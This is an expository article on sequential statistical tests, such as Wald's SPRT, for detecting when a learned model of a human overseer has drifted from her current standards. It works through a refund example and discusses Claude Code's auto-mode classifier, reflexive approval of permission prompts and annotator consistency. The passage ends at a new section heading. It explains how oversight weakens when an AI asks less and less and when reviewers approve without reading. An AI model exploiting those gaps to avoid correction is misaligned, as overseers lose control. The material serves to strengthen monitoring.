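# Sequential statistical tests for detecting that a learned model of an overseer has gone stale

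## What it means for a model of an overseer to go stale

An AI system that is supposed to follow someone's judgment can learn to predict that judgment and ask for it only occasionally. The person whose judgment counts, or a group treated as one person, is called the overseer, and the learned predictor is called the overseer model. Predictions save the overseer much work, but they are based on past answers. If the overseer's views change, the predictions still reflect the old ones, and only new answers from the overseer can reveal the difference. Sequential statistical tests suit this problem because they update the evidence with each new answer, so they can raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough instead of waiting for a fixed number of answers.

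### The set-up

Cases arrive one at a time. At step t the system sees the case, x_t, and the overseer model's prediction, f(x_t). It learns the overseer's answer, y_t, only if it asks, and we call an answer obtained this way a fresh answer. The loss is 1 if f(x_t) and y_t differ and 0 if they match. The loss occurs whether or not the system asks, but the system observes it only by asking. The disagreement rate is the share of cases with a loss of 1. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same setup for a learner with a mentor. There, q_t is 1 when the learner asks and 0 when it does not, and the learner observes the correct action multiplied by q_t, so it gets no information about that action unless it asks.

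An overseer model is stale if its disagreement rate has risen above a tolerated level because the overseer's standards have changed. A model that was never accurate also has a high disagreement rate, but its rate was high from the start, perhaps because it had too few past answers to learn from. More answers of the same kind may fix that problem, whereas training a stale model further on the overseer's old answers only fits it more closely to the abandoned standard. A rate of 16% today is compatible with either fault, so telling them apart requires a record of the rate from when the model went into service.

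In this running example, which uses invented figures, a retailer's system decides refund requests on behalf of the head of customer service. It makes 1,000 decisions a day and sends her 20 of those cases, picked at random, to answer herself. While the overseer model is sound, its predictions differ from her answers in 8% of cases, partly because she does not always answer the same case the same way. Then she becomes stricter about opened goods, and the rate rises to 16%. Over a full day's decisions, mismatched predictions rise from about 80 to about 160. Only the mismatches among her 20 answers can be observed, and their daily average rises from 1.6 to 3.2.

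### Agents that ask less and less

The problem has a theoretical counterpart in work on agents that defer to a mentor, which is a human or a trusted policy that can choose actions for the agent. (A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the current situation or the whole history so far.) When some mistakes are irreparable, an agent cannot safely learn by trying everything, so it lets the mentor choose in difficult situations. The agent is also meant to need less help over time, and there are proofs that it does.

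In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) study an agent that plans for the worst case among the world-models it finds most credible. At each step, it also draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. If this reward exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor for that step. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. The mentor's policy may involve chance and depend on the entire history; it only has to belong to a countable set of policies that the agent considers possible from the outset. The agent updates its beliefs about the mentor only on steps where it defers.

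That agent pursues reward and treats the mentor as a guide. The imitation learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) is closer to an overseer model because it tries to act as a human demonstrator would. It keeps the most credible models of the demonstrator, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. It therefore asks where the models disagree. Here too, the probability of asking converges to zero, in the sense that the expected value of its cube does. In a toy simulation where a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, the learner asked about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs.

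Like the 2020 paper, this one assumes only that the demonstrator's policy lies in a known countable class, and Cohen and colleagues point out that such a policy "may qualitatively change over time". The theorems therefore cover a demonstrator who changes standards on some future date, but the model that describes her may have a very low prior weight. In one prior that they suggest, a candidate's weight halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. The refund system goes through 365,000 steps in a year, and specifying one of them takes about 18.5 bits. That makes a change on an arbitrary date about 365,000 times less credible at the outset than no change, even before counting the bits needed to describe the new standards. The learner must use a cut-off low enough to keep such candidates, and a lower cut-off generally means more questions. With a higher cut-off, the remaining models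 can all predict the old standard, which leaves the learner no reason to ask.

Two papers from Berkeley assume that the overseer, which they call the mentor, never changes its policy. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the mentor "has a fixed policy", which may be suboptimal. The policy must permit local generalization, meaning that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as good for a similar input. The paper's positive result also requires the policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough for standard online learning. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that without this restriction, any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than time does arbitrarily badly in the worst case. A 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the positive result to agents whose actions shape the situations they meet later. The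 mentor's policy is again fixed before the first step, and the mentor then reports what it prescribes. If n numbers describe a situation and the run lasts T steps, the expected number of questions grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which for n = 1 is T^(3/4).

The 2025 algorithm queries the mentor when a situation is far from every stored situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. It never discards a stored answer, so a familiar case still counts as familiar after the mentor has had a change of mind. The algorithm also queries at random, with a probability that is constant during a run and smaller for longer planned runs, and these are the queries that could expose a change in familiar cases. For n = 1 and a one-year run of the refund system, there would be about 41 of them a day, which is a respectable sample. But the algorithm treats each mismatch as evidence against some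 candidate policies and for others, and it has no hypothesis under which the mentor has changed.

A mentor who changes gradually still satisfies the fixed-policy assumption if the date counts as part of the situation, because one policy then covers cases and dates together. But adding the date can weaken the bound on the number of questions, which contains a factor that grows with the spread of the situations encountered. If the date advances by a set amount at every step, that factor grows with T and the bound no longer guarantees that questions become rare.

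*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the newest result in this line, describes an agent with one or more mentor policies, each with a preset probability of selection. These policies may depend on the whole history, and the agent does not try to predict them. The agent hands over control to a mentor when its own estimate of future reward falls below a threshold. It also does so at random, starting a mentor-guided stretch at step t with probability t^(-1/3). The paper's safety result is that the agent avoids simple unprecedented actions that the mentors would avoid, so its safety depends on the mentors being safe.

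Asking a mentor less and less makes sense if the mentor never changes, because the agent has less and less to learn, but it also removes the evidence that would reveal a change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) states this most bluntly, in a lemma about two environments that show the agent identical inputs and differ only in when the user's preferences switch. An agent that neither asks before acting nor uses feedback afterwards has only those inputs to work from, so it behaves identically in both.

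The same reasoning applies to any stretch in which an agent that sometimes asks happens not to. Suppose a designer wants an alarm within w steps of a change. The chance of at least one question in those w steps is at most the sum of the w query probabilities, and if the probabilities tend to zero, so does their sum. Until the first question, the data look exactly as they would without a change. So whatever test the designer uses, a late change can raise the chance of an alarm in those w steps by at most that vanishing sum.

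How soon this becomes a problem depends on the schedule. Suppose the refund system asked with Ebtekar and Cohen's probability t^(-1/3) and got one fresh answer each time. (In their scheme the mentor acts for a whole stretch, so the answers would be more numerous and come in clumps.) It would ask about 20 questions a day by day 125, 10 a day by day 1,000 and 5 a day by day 8,000. At those rates, collecting 100 fresh answers would take roughly 5, 10 and 20 days. This slow decline might be tolerable for a system with a working life of a few years. Cohen and Hutter's result gives no rate. If the deferral probabilities add up to a finite total, the mentor acts only finitely often, and a change after the last occasion can never be detected.

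### A deployed case: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding tool, in which an AI model runs commands and edits files. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before such actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on several plans would run in auto mode, where a classifier decides which actions go ahead. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user.

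The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode replaces the user's approval but does not predict it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier applies a policy, checking each proposed action against rules on what to block, then exceptions, then what the user has authorized in the session. An overseer model in the strict sense would learn from a user's earlier approvals to predict their answer to the next prompt. Such a model would be of little use for permission prompts. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of them, so a predictor that always predicted "approve" would be wrong only 3% of the time, yet it would let through every dangerous command.

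Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but two other findings favor reflex. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do refuse some requests, although a plan offers more to object to than a single command. And in a study with 1,053 paid testers, a vendor replaced one permission prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. Testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, against 89% for the classifier, and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and the vendor was also promoting the product. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain without some loss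 of attention.

A fresh answer is useful only if it reflects the overseer's current standards. If the head of customer service approves whatever appears on her screen, her standards can become much stricter without changing how often she disagrees with the model. Asking her more often could make this problem worse.

### How much one fresh answer shows

We assume that she reads the cases and that each fresh answer is independent of the others. The null hypothesis is that the disagreement rate is still 8%, and the alternative is that it has risen to 16%. A false alarm is declaring a change when the null hypothesis is true, and a missed change is failing to declare one when the rate has risen.

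Any rule trades false alarms against misses. Suppose the retailer raised an alarm on every day with four or more disagreements among the 20 fresh answers. If the model were sound, that would happen on about 7% of days, or once a fortnight. If the model were stale, the rule would miss it on about 60% of days. Raising the threshold to five cuts false alarms to about 2% of days but increases misses to 79%. Twenty answers are too few for a good decision, and the rule makes the problem worse by discarding them each evening.

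The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed answers if the disagreement rate is 16%, divided by their probability if the rate is 8%. Each disagreement multiplies the ratio by 0.16/0.08 = 2, and each agreement multiplies it by 0.84/0.92, or about 0.913. A day with three disagreements and 17 agreements multiplies it by about 1.7, which is mild evidence of a change. A day with one disagreement and 19 agreements multiplies it by about 0.36. The ratio is not the probability that the model is stale, which also depends on how likely a change was beforehand.

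Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, a disagreement adds 0.693 and an agreement subtracts 0.091, so it takes between seven and eight agreements to cancel one disagreement. If the rate really is 16%, the average contribution of a fresh answer is

0.16 × ln(0.16/0.08) + 0.84 × ln(0.84/0.92) ≈ 0.1109 − 0.0764 = 0.0345 nats.

This average, the information per answer, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the changed rate and the tolerated one. If the rate is still 8%, the same sum with weights 0.08 and 0.92 is about −0.028, so the log likelihood ratio falls on average while the model is sound. At 20 fresh answers a day, a stale model yields about 0.69 nats a day, which roughly doubles the likelihood ratio daily. The ratio takes about 134 answers on average to rise from 1 to 100, a little under a week.

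Smaller changes are much harder to detect. A rise from 8% to 12% yields only 0.0095 nats per answer, little more than a quarter of what a rise from 8% to 16% yields. A higher baseline also makes changes harder to detect. A rise from 1% to 9% would yield 0.121 nats, three and a half times as much as the equal rise from 8% to 16%. Even a perfect model would not remove the part of the baseline that comes from the overseer's own inconsistency.

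## Measuring how often the overseer disagrees with themselves

The 8% baseline in the refund example mixes two kinds of mismatch. Sometimes the overseer model is wrong about what the head of customer service thinks, and sometimes it is right but she gives an answer that is unusual for her. Better training reduces only the model's mistakes. The retailer should estimate both parts before it tests for staleness, because every later test compares new answers with the baseline, so an error in the baseline affects them all.

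### The noise floor

Suppose the overseer answers every case with either "refund" or "refuse". Her usual answer to a case is the one she would give more often than not if she judged it afresh many times. She departs from it with probability e, which is below one half. A perfect overseer model always predicts the usual answer, so it disagrees with a fresh answer exactly when she departs from it. Its disagreement rate, the noise floor, is therefore e.

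Nobody can observe the usual answer directly, but the retailer can put the same case to her twice. Her two answers differ if she departs from the usual answer the first time only, which has probability e(1 − e), or the second time only, which has the same probability. If d is the share of repeated pairs that differ, then

d = 2e(1 − e), which gives e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

In the refund example, suppose 10% of repeated pairs differ. Then e = (1 − √0.8)/2, or about 5.3%, so using 10% as the floor would nearly double it. The mismatches above the floor come from the model's errors. If the model predicts something other than the overseer's usual answer in a share m of cases, its disagreement rate is e + m(1 − 2e). Setting this rate to 8% gives an m of about 3%.

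This calculation treats every case as equally uncertain, which is rarely true. If e varies across cases with mean ē, the share of differing pairs is

d = 2ē(1 − ē) − 2Var(e),

so the simple formula underestimates the floor. In the extreme case, she never wavers on 80% of requests and tosses a mental coin on the other 20%. Her paired answers then differ on half of the coin-toss cases, or 10% of all cases, and a perfect model is also wrong on half of them. The floor is 10%. A result of 10% differing pairs is thus compatible with any floor from 5.3% to 10%. The model's measured rate narrows the range, because no model can stay below the floor in the long run, and this one disagrees with her only 8% of the time.

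Estimating the floor separately for each difficulty level narrows the estimate further. If 80% of requests are clear-cut and 20% are borderline, and repeated pairs differ in 5% of the clear-cut cases and 30% of the borderline ones, then 10% of pairs still differ overall. The two floors are 2.6% and 18.4%, with a weighted average of 5.7%. Separate floors also help when the mix of cases changes. If borderline requests rise to 40% of the total after Christmas, the overall floor rises to 8.9% even though her standards haven't changed.

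### How consistent people are

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024, extended in 2026) measured people's consistency as a benchmark for simulations of them. They recruited 1,052 US adults, using quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant talked to an AI voice interviewer for about two hours, then answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), filled in a personality inventory and played economic games for real money. About two weeks later, participants repeated everything except the interview. The researchers then gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, information about each participant and had it predict answers it had not been shown.

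On 150 survey questions, simulations based on demographic details alone matched the participant's answer 60.4% of the time, barely better than always choosing the sample's most common answer (59.3%). Interviews raised accuracy to 69.4%, and interviews combined with other survey answers raised it to 72.8%. A smaller open-weight model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. The participants themselves repeated their earlier answer 79.5% of the time (88.4% on yes/no questions and 72.3% on ordered-scale questions).

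The noise floor is lower than the share of differing pairs unless the unstable answers are pure coin tosses, so the highest accuracy a model could reach may be above 79.5%. On the yes/no questions, 11.6% of pairs differed, which puts the floor between 6.2% and 11.6% by the formulas above. A perfect predictor would have matched between 88.4% and 93.8% of answers. The trained model matched 86.1%, and may have had more room to improve than the comparison with participants suggests.

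Some of the inconsistency could be real change of opinion. Park and colleagues argue that two weeks is too short for opinions to change much. They compared 131 of their questions with published reliability figures from surveys that questioned the same people again after two years. Their own participants were more consistent on 108 of the 131 questions, as one would expect over a shorter gap.

The simulations were far more consistent than the people. When the researchers ran the simulations of 200 participants a second time, the simulations gave the same answer to 95–96% of the survey questions, compared with 80% for the participants themselves two weeks apart. On personality questions, the figures were 91–92% and 58%. A retailer that ran the overseer model twice to save the overseer's time, and treated the model's variation as hers, would get a floor that is much too low.

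Self-consistency depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert corrected grammatical labels in medieval Latin documents, where the same formulas recur. When passages came up again weeks or months later, the expert chose the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and attached words to the same grammatical head every time. The paper treats these figures as an upper bound, because formulaic text is the easiest to label consistently. Preferences are much less stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then compared them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. If these were simple two-way choices with equal uncertainty, any model would mispredict at least 20% of them. Judgments of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that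 the researchers tested models only on judgments of "much better".

Other judgment tasks fall in between. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators kept their label on 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), participants changed their answers to repeated kidney-allocation scenarios 6–20% of the time on average. Experts can be inconsistent too. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the causal function of each, in runs months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but labelled the segments differently in every myth.

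Many studies report consistency after correcting for chance, but the formula for the floor requires raw agreement. For example, *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports a mean self-agreement of 0.442 for people labelling techniques of social influence (0.514 for experts and 0.394 for non-experts), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) applies a similar measure, Cohen's kappa, to repeated questions. Kappa is (A − C)/(1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. If the head of customer service approves 70% of requests and repeats her answer 90% of the time, kappa is 0.76. If she approves 95% of requests, two unrelated answers would agree 90.5% of the time, so 90% agreement would be no better than chance. A low kappa is therefore a useful sign that the answers may have little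 to do with the cases, even when raw agreement is high.

### Collecting the repeats

The usual method is test-retest, which *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes as giving annotators some of the same items again after some time. Each repeat uses up a question that could have gone to a new case. The refund system can halve the number of extra questions by repeating cases the overseer has already answered, so that each pair needs only one more answer.

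Existing records may already contain near-repeats, which can be used without asking the overseer anything new. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched two preference datasets for similar prompts scored by the same annotator, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. Such gaps were common for the typical annotator. Some may have been justified by differences between the prompts, so this approach probably overstates how often overseers disagree with themselves.

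The gap between the two answers should be long enough for her to forget the first one and short enough that her standards don't change. If she remembers, the pairs agree too often and the estimated floor is too low. If her standards change, the retailer counts a real change as noise and the floor is too high. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) notes that people in its two human benchmarks, with gaps of ten days and two years, are at least as reliable as measured, because some of them really did change their minds. For refunds, two weeks is a reasonable start, since at 20 questions a day she would answer about 280 in between.

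The overseer should not be able to tell which cases are repeats. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the patients' features and swapped which patient appeared on the left. The refund system can mix a few repeats into each day's 20 cases and vary the layout. It should sample both clear-cut and borderline requests. Staff should assign those labels before she answers, because calling a case borderline on the grounds that she changed her mind about it would make the borderline floor too high.

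The screen should also hide the overseer's earlier answer and the model's prediction. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a similar practice at Meta, where a language model judge grades conversations between customers and automated business agents. A human reviewer labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's verdict, to limit anchoring, the tendency to drift toward an answer one has already seen. If the two agree, their label is final. Otherwise, a second reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning.

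A test of staleness should count only blind first answers as fresh. The retailer can show the head of customer service the prediction afterwards and let her reconsider, which may well lead to a better decision about that refund, but her revised answer is partly a response to the model. Second answers in repeated pairs are good for estimating the floor. But if the model trained on the first answers, it has an unfair advantage on those cases, so the test should leave the second answers out of its disagreement rate.

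Estimating the floor precisely takes many repeats. If 10 of 100 pairs differ, the usual 95% interval for d runs from about 4% to 16%, which corresponds to a floor between 2% and 9% even if all cases are equally uncertain. With 400 pairs, if the same share differ, the range for the floor is 3.7% to 7.0%. Collecting 400 pairs at five repeats a day takes 80 days, so the retailer may prefer to use most of her questions for repeats before the system goes into service.

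The direction of her changes is also worth recording. In the antithesis study, one annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like noise. If nearly all her changes went one way, that would look more like drift, and the retailer would need to restart the baseline. Repeating items within a single day would not be enough to detect drift. The study's other annotator labelled two batches on different days, and their use of "annoying" on one group of items rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between the batches but was flat within each.

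### When she approves without reading

Suppose she reads a random half of the cases and approves the rest without reading them, as many Claude Code users may do with permission prompts. If her screen shows the system's proposed decision, approving means agreeing with the prediction, so only the cases she reads can produce a mismatch. The measured disagreement rate therefore halves, to 4% while the model is sound and 8% once it is stale. If she was attentive when the retailer set the baseline and stopped reading half the cases later, a stale model would produce the same 8% rate that the retailer expects from a sound one.

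If the screen shows only the customer's request, approving it means granting the refund, which disagrees with every prediction of "refuse". If the model predicts "refuse" in 30% of cases, the measured disagreement rate is 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 30% = 19% for a sound model and 23% for a stale one. Inattention now causes a sharp rise in disagreement, which someone will investigate. This is another reason to hide the prediction. The answers are still poor evidence about her standards, because distinguishing 23% from 19% yields only about 0.005 nats per answer, a seventh of what attentive answers yield.

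On either screen, the real rise of eight points shrinks to four. Luo and Gao give a general formula for this. If reviewers report a fault with probability TPR when it is present and FPR when it is absent, and the true rate is p, the expected measured rate is

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

As long as TPR and FPR stay the same, any change in p is multiplied by TPR − FPR, which they call the net detection rate. When this rate is zero, the labels carry no information about the fault. Automated judges at Meta had been in production for more than a year, with acceptable results on each component, when a first audit measured their net detection rate for failures caused by the agent's own limitations. It was −0.022, which means the judges were no better than chance at finding those failures.

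Repeated cases cannot reveal this sort of inattention. Someone who approves everything never contradicts herself, so the estimated floor is zero, and kappa is undefined because expected chance agreement is 100%. Very high consistency on a subjective task is therefore suspicious. Shvets proposes a similar check for supposedly human annotations, because the language models in that study were more consistent across runs than the expert. Late in Meta's audit, the reviewers' labels stopped disagreeing with the audit's reference labels entirely, and Luo and Gao call the human score from that point "unmeasurable rather than perfect".

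Planted cases are a better check. Meta puts items with known answers into its reviewers' queues without telling them. Keswani and colleagues included two attention checks per session, and 1,227 of their 1,410 participants passed all of them. The retailer could plant a request with a receipt from a different shop. The right answer has to be one that no plausible change in her standards would alter, because otherwise a missed check could be a change of mind. The share of planted cases she catches gives a rough estimate of how often she reads the requests. Planted cases are needed even if the prediction is hidden. If the model predicted "refuse" in only 8% of cases, approving every request by reflex would produce an 8% disagreement rate, the same as the baseline.

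### Choosing the tolerated level

The tolerated level has to be above the noise floor, since even a perfect model would exceed a lower one. It should also allow for the errors the model made at launch, or the test will flag those errors as new. In the refund example, the retailer tolerates 8%, the model's mismatch rate at launch. Of the resulting 80 mismatches a day, about 53 would remain with a perfect model. If the other 27 are too many, the retailer should improve the model before launching it.

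The test of 8% against 16% allows for a disagreement rate somewhat above 8%. The evidence from disagreements and agreements balances at a rate of about 11.6%. Below that rate, the evidence for a change falls on average, so it does not tend to build up against a sound model whose true disagreement rate is 9%.

Larger errors in the baseline can cause repeated false alarms. Suppose the retailer records 4% when the true rate is 8%, perhaps because the overseer could see the predictions during the baseline period, or because the model had trained on the same cases. The retailer then tests for a doubling from 4% to 8%. A sound model already disagrees with the overseer 8% of the time, so each fresh answer adds, on average, 0.016 nats of evidence for a change that has not happened. At 20 answers a day, the likelihood ratio reaches 100 after about two weeks and triggers an alarm. The retailer investigates,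 finds nothing, restarts the test and gets another alarm about two weeks later.

Recording too high a rate can hide staleness. Suppose the true rate is 8% but the retailer records 12%, perhaps after a month with many borderline requests. It then tests for a doubling to 24%. If the head of customer service becomes stricter and the true rate rises to 16%, each answer lowers the evidence of staleness by 0.012 nats on average, and the retailer wrongly concludes that the model is still current.

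A baseline estimated from about 177 fresh answers, or nine days' worth, has a 95% margin of error of four points. Cutting the margin to two points takes about 35 days, and cutting it to one takes about 140. A retailer that cannot wait can set the tolerated level at the top of the margin. After 35 days that would be 10%, which guards against most false alarms caused by a low estimate. This slows detection, because each answer provides only 0.017 nats of evidence for distinguishing 16% from 10%, half as much as for distinguishing 16% from 8%.

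### A limit that follows human disagreement

A fixed limit can be too strict in a week of hard cases. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Netflix varies the limit with the difficulty of the sample. Netflix's system writes short explanations of why it recommends a title, and a language-model judge decides which are good enough to show. Each week the team samples about 300 explanations, including some the judge passed at once, some it passed after revision and some it rejected, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority label serves as the reference.

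The team scores the judge and every rater against that reference, using measures such as the share of bad explanations they reject. An alert goes off if the judge's score is more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. When the sample is hard, the raters disagree more, so the standard deviation grows and the alert threshold drops. The team applies the same rule separately to newly added titles, where it expects the judge to start diverging from the raters first.

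The judge stayed within the band in every weekly sample during a five-week trial, so the rule raised no alerts and never triggered retuning. This is some evidence that the rule rarely raises false alarms, but it is no evidence that the rule would detect a stale judge. The band can also be wide. If three raters score 95%, 90% and 85%, the standard deviation is five points and the lower limit is 80%, so a judge that starts level with the average rater could double its error rate from 10% to 20% without an alert. But the comparison also puts the judge at a disadvantage, because each rater's vote helps decide the majority. If three raters err independently in 10% of cases, each matches the majority 91% of the time, while an equally accurate judge outside the panel matches it about 88% of the time.

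This band suits a panel that acts as one overseer. For a single overseer, the retailer can use her repeated answers to the same requests and require the model to disagree with her no more often than she disagrees with herself. In the refund example that limit is 10%, above both the 5.3% floor and the model's 8% disagreement rate. The limit would rightly rise in a season of borderline requests. It would also rise if she changed her mind between repeats, so the retailer should set it from repeats collected during a stable period and adjust it only for the mix of easy and hard cases.

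## Checking once whether the model is still right

Once the retailer has set a tolerated level, it can audit the overseer model whenever something casts doubt on it, such as a new returns policy or a run of complaints. In an audit, the head of customer service answers randomly chosen cases until the retailer can decide whether the model is sound or stale. We assume that her standards don't change during those few days, so there is a single disagreement rate. It is 8% if the model is sound and 16% if it is stale.

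### A fixed number of answers

The simplest audit sets the number of answers in advance, counts the disagreements and calls the model stale if the count reaches a cut-off. Suppose the retailer accepts a 5% chance of calling a sound model stale and a 5% chance of the opposite mistake. A normally distributed count exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the cut-off should lie that far above the mean for a sound model and that far below the mean for a stale one. With n answers, the means are 0.08n and 0.16n, and the standard deviations are √(0.08 × 0.92 × n) and √(0.16 × 0.84 × n). Both conditions hold when

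√n = 1.645 × (√(0.08 × 0.92) + √(0.16 × 0.84)) / (0.16 − 0.08) ≈ 13.1,

or n ≈ 172. At 20 questions a day, that takes nearly nine days. The retailer then calls the model stale if at least 20 of the 172 answers disagree with the predictions. The exact error rates for this cut-off are about 6% and 4%, since the normal curve is only an approximation. Distinguishing 8% from 12% in the same way would take about 600 answers, or a month.

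A different calculation applies to mistakes that should almost never happen. Suppose the retailer wants to show that the model approves blatantly fraudulent claims in less than 1% of cases. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no such mistake in n answers would be 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 answers without such a mistake show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. In general, ruling out a rate r with error probability δ takes at least ln δ / ln(1 − r) answers without a mistake. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula in a method for stopping AI agents whose attempts at a task are likely to fail. There the formula gives the smallest number of successful past attempts needed to calibrate an alarm, and with fewer the method never raises one.

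This test often fails good models. A model whose true rate of fraud mistakes is 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making none in 299 answers. Allowing one mistake raises the requirement to 473 answers and the chance of passing to 32%. The zero-mistake rule is useless for ordinary disagreements, because even a perfect model would disagree with her at the noise-floor rate.

### Wald's sequential test

A fixed sample wastes questions when the result is clear early. If 15 of the first 40 answers disagreed, that result would be over 3,000 times as probable at a disagreement rate of 16% as at 8%, yet the retailer would still ask another 132 questions. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) presented the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which can stop after any answer.

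The SPRT uses the likelihood ratio introduced at the start of the refund example, which doubles with each disagreement and falls a little with each agreement. The retailer picks an upper threshold B and a lower threshold A, then keeps asking questions until the ratio reaches one of them. It calls the model stale if the ratio rises to B and sound if the ratio falls to A. In logarithms, the audit ends when the sum of the answers' contributions rises to ln B or falls to ln A.

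The thresholds follow from the error rates that the retailer will accept. Let α be the probability of calling a sound model stale, and β the probability of calling a stale model sound. Every sequence of answers that ends at or above B is at least B times as probable if the rate is 16% as if it is 8%. Adding up all these sequences gives

P("stale" if the rate is 16%) ≥ B × P("stale" if the rate is 8%).

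The left side is 1 − β and the right side is Bα, so α is at most (1 − β)/B. The same argument for the lower threshold shows that β is at most A(1 − α). Wald's approximation treats both limits as exact, which gives

B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α).

With both error rates set at 5%, B is 19 and A is 1/19, so the test stops when the sum reaches +2.944 or −2.944. Either five disagreements or 33 agreements in a row would end the audit.

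The expected number of answers follows from Wald's identity, which states that the average final sum equals the average number of terms multiplied by the average term. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves this for any sum of independent terms with the same distribution. If the model is stale, the sum ends near +2.944 in 95% of audits and near −2.944 in the other 5%, so its average is about 2.650. Each answer adds 0.0345 on average, so the audit needs about 2.650/0.0345 = 77 answers. If the model is sound, the average final sum is −2.650 and each answer adds −0.0282 on average, which gives about 94 answers. The audit therefore takes four or five days on average instead of nearly nine.

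These figures are slightly too low because the sum rarely lands exactly on a threshold. The last disagreement usually carries it past +2.944, and this overshoot adds about seven answers to the average for a stale model and three for a sound one. The overshoot also usually makes the error rates a little lower than planned. A retailer that wants error rates guaranteed to be at most 5%, rather than approximately 5%, can use thresholds of 20 and 1/20, which require about two more answers.

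An exercise in the MIT notes gives a case with no overshoot. Each observation doubles or halves the likelihood ratio, and the probability of doubling is one third under one hypothesis and two thirds under the other. A fixed-sample test needs 23 observations to keep both error rates below 5%. An SPRT with thresholds of 32 and 1/32 needs about 14 on average and has error rates of 3%.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that, among all tests of the same two hypotheses with error rates no higher than the SPRT's, the SPRT needs the fewest answers on average, whichever hypothesis is true. A test therefore cannot find stale models faster on average than the SPRT by taking longer over sound ones, unless it allows higher error rates.

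The theorem is about averages, so a single audit can still be long. In the refund example, about one audit in ten takes more than the 172 answers used in the fixed sample. If the retailer has a deadline, it can stop at 172 and decide by the sign of the sum, which slightly raises the error rates.

### When the true rate lies in between

The theorem also assumes that the disagreement rate is exactly 8% or exactly 16%. A real rate might be 10% or 14%, and then the SPRT still gives one of its two verdicts, but more slowly. Wald's approximations give these results for the refund example:

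| True disagreement rate | Chance of the verdict "stale" | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 94 |
| 10% | 23% | 128 |
| 11.6% | 50% | 137 |
| 14% | 84% | 107 |
| 16% | 95% | 77 |

At the balance point of 11.6%, the sum moves up and down until it reaches one of the thresholds by chance. Wald's identity cannot give the average length here, because the average sum and the average contribution are both zero, but a similar identity for squares can. The average squared sum at the end, 2.944², equals the average number of answers multiplied by the average squared contribution, 0.063, so the test takes 137 answers on average.

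That is still fewer than 172, but the advantage disappears if the retailer demands much lower error rates. With 0.1% errors, auditing a model with an 11.6% disagreement rate would take about 757 answers on average, compared with about 607 for a fixed sample. Disagreement rates outside the range don't cause this problem. A model that disagrees with her 24% of the time would fail after about 30 answers.

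When the true rate is about midway between the two rates being tested, the audit is almost as likely to pass the model as to fail it. The retailer should therefore set the higher rate at the lowest level that would justify the cost of retraining. If a rate of 12% would already be unacceptable, the retailer shouldn't test 8% against 16%, because that audit would pass a model with a 12% rate more than 40% of the time.

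### A test that works by betting

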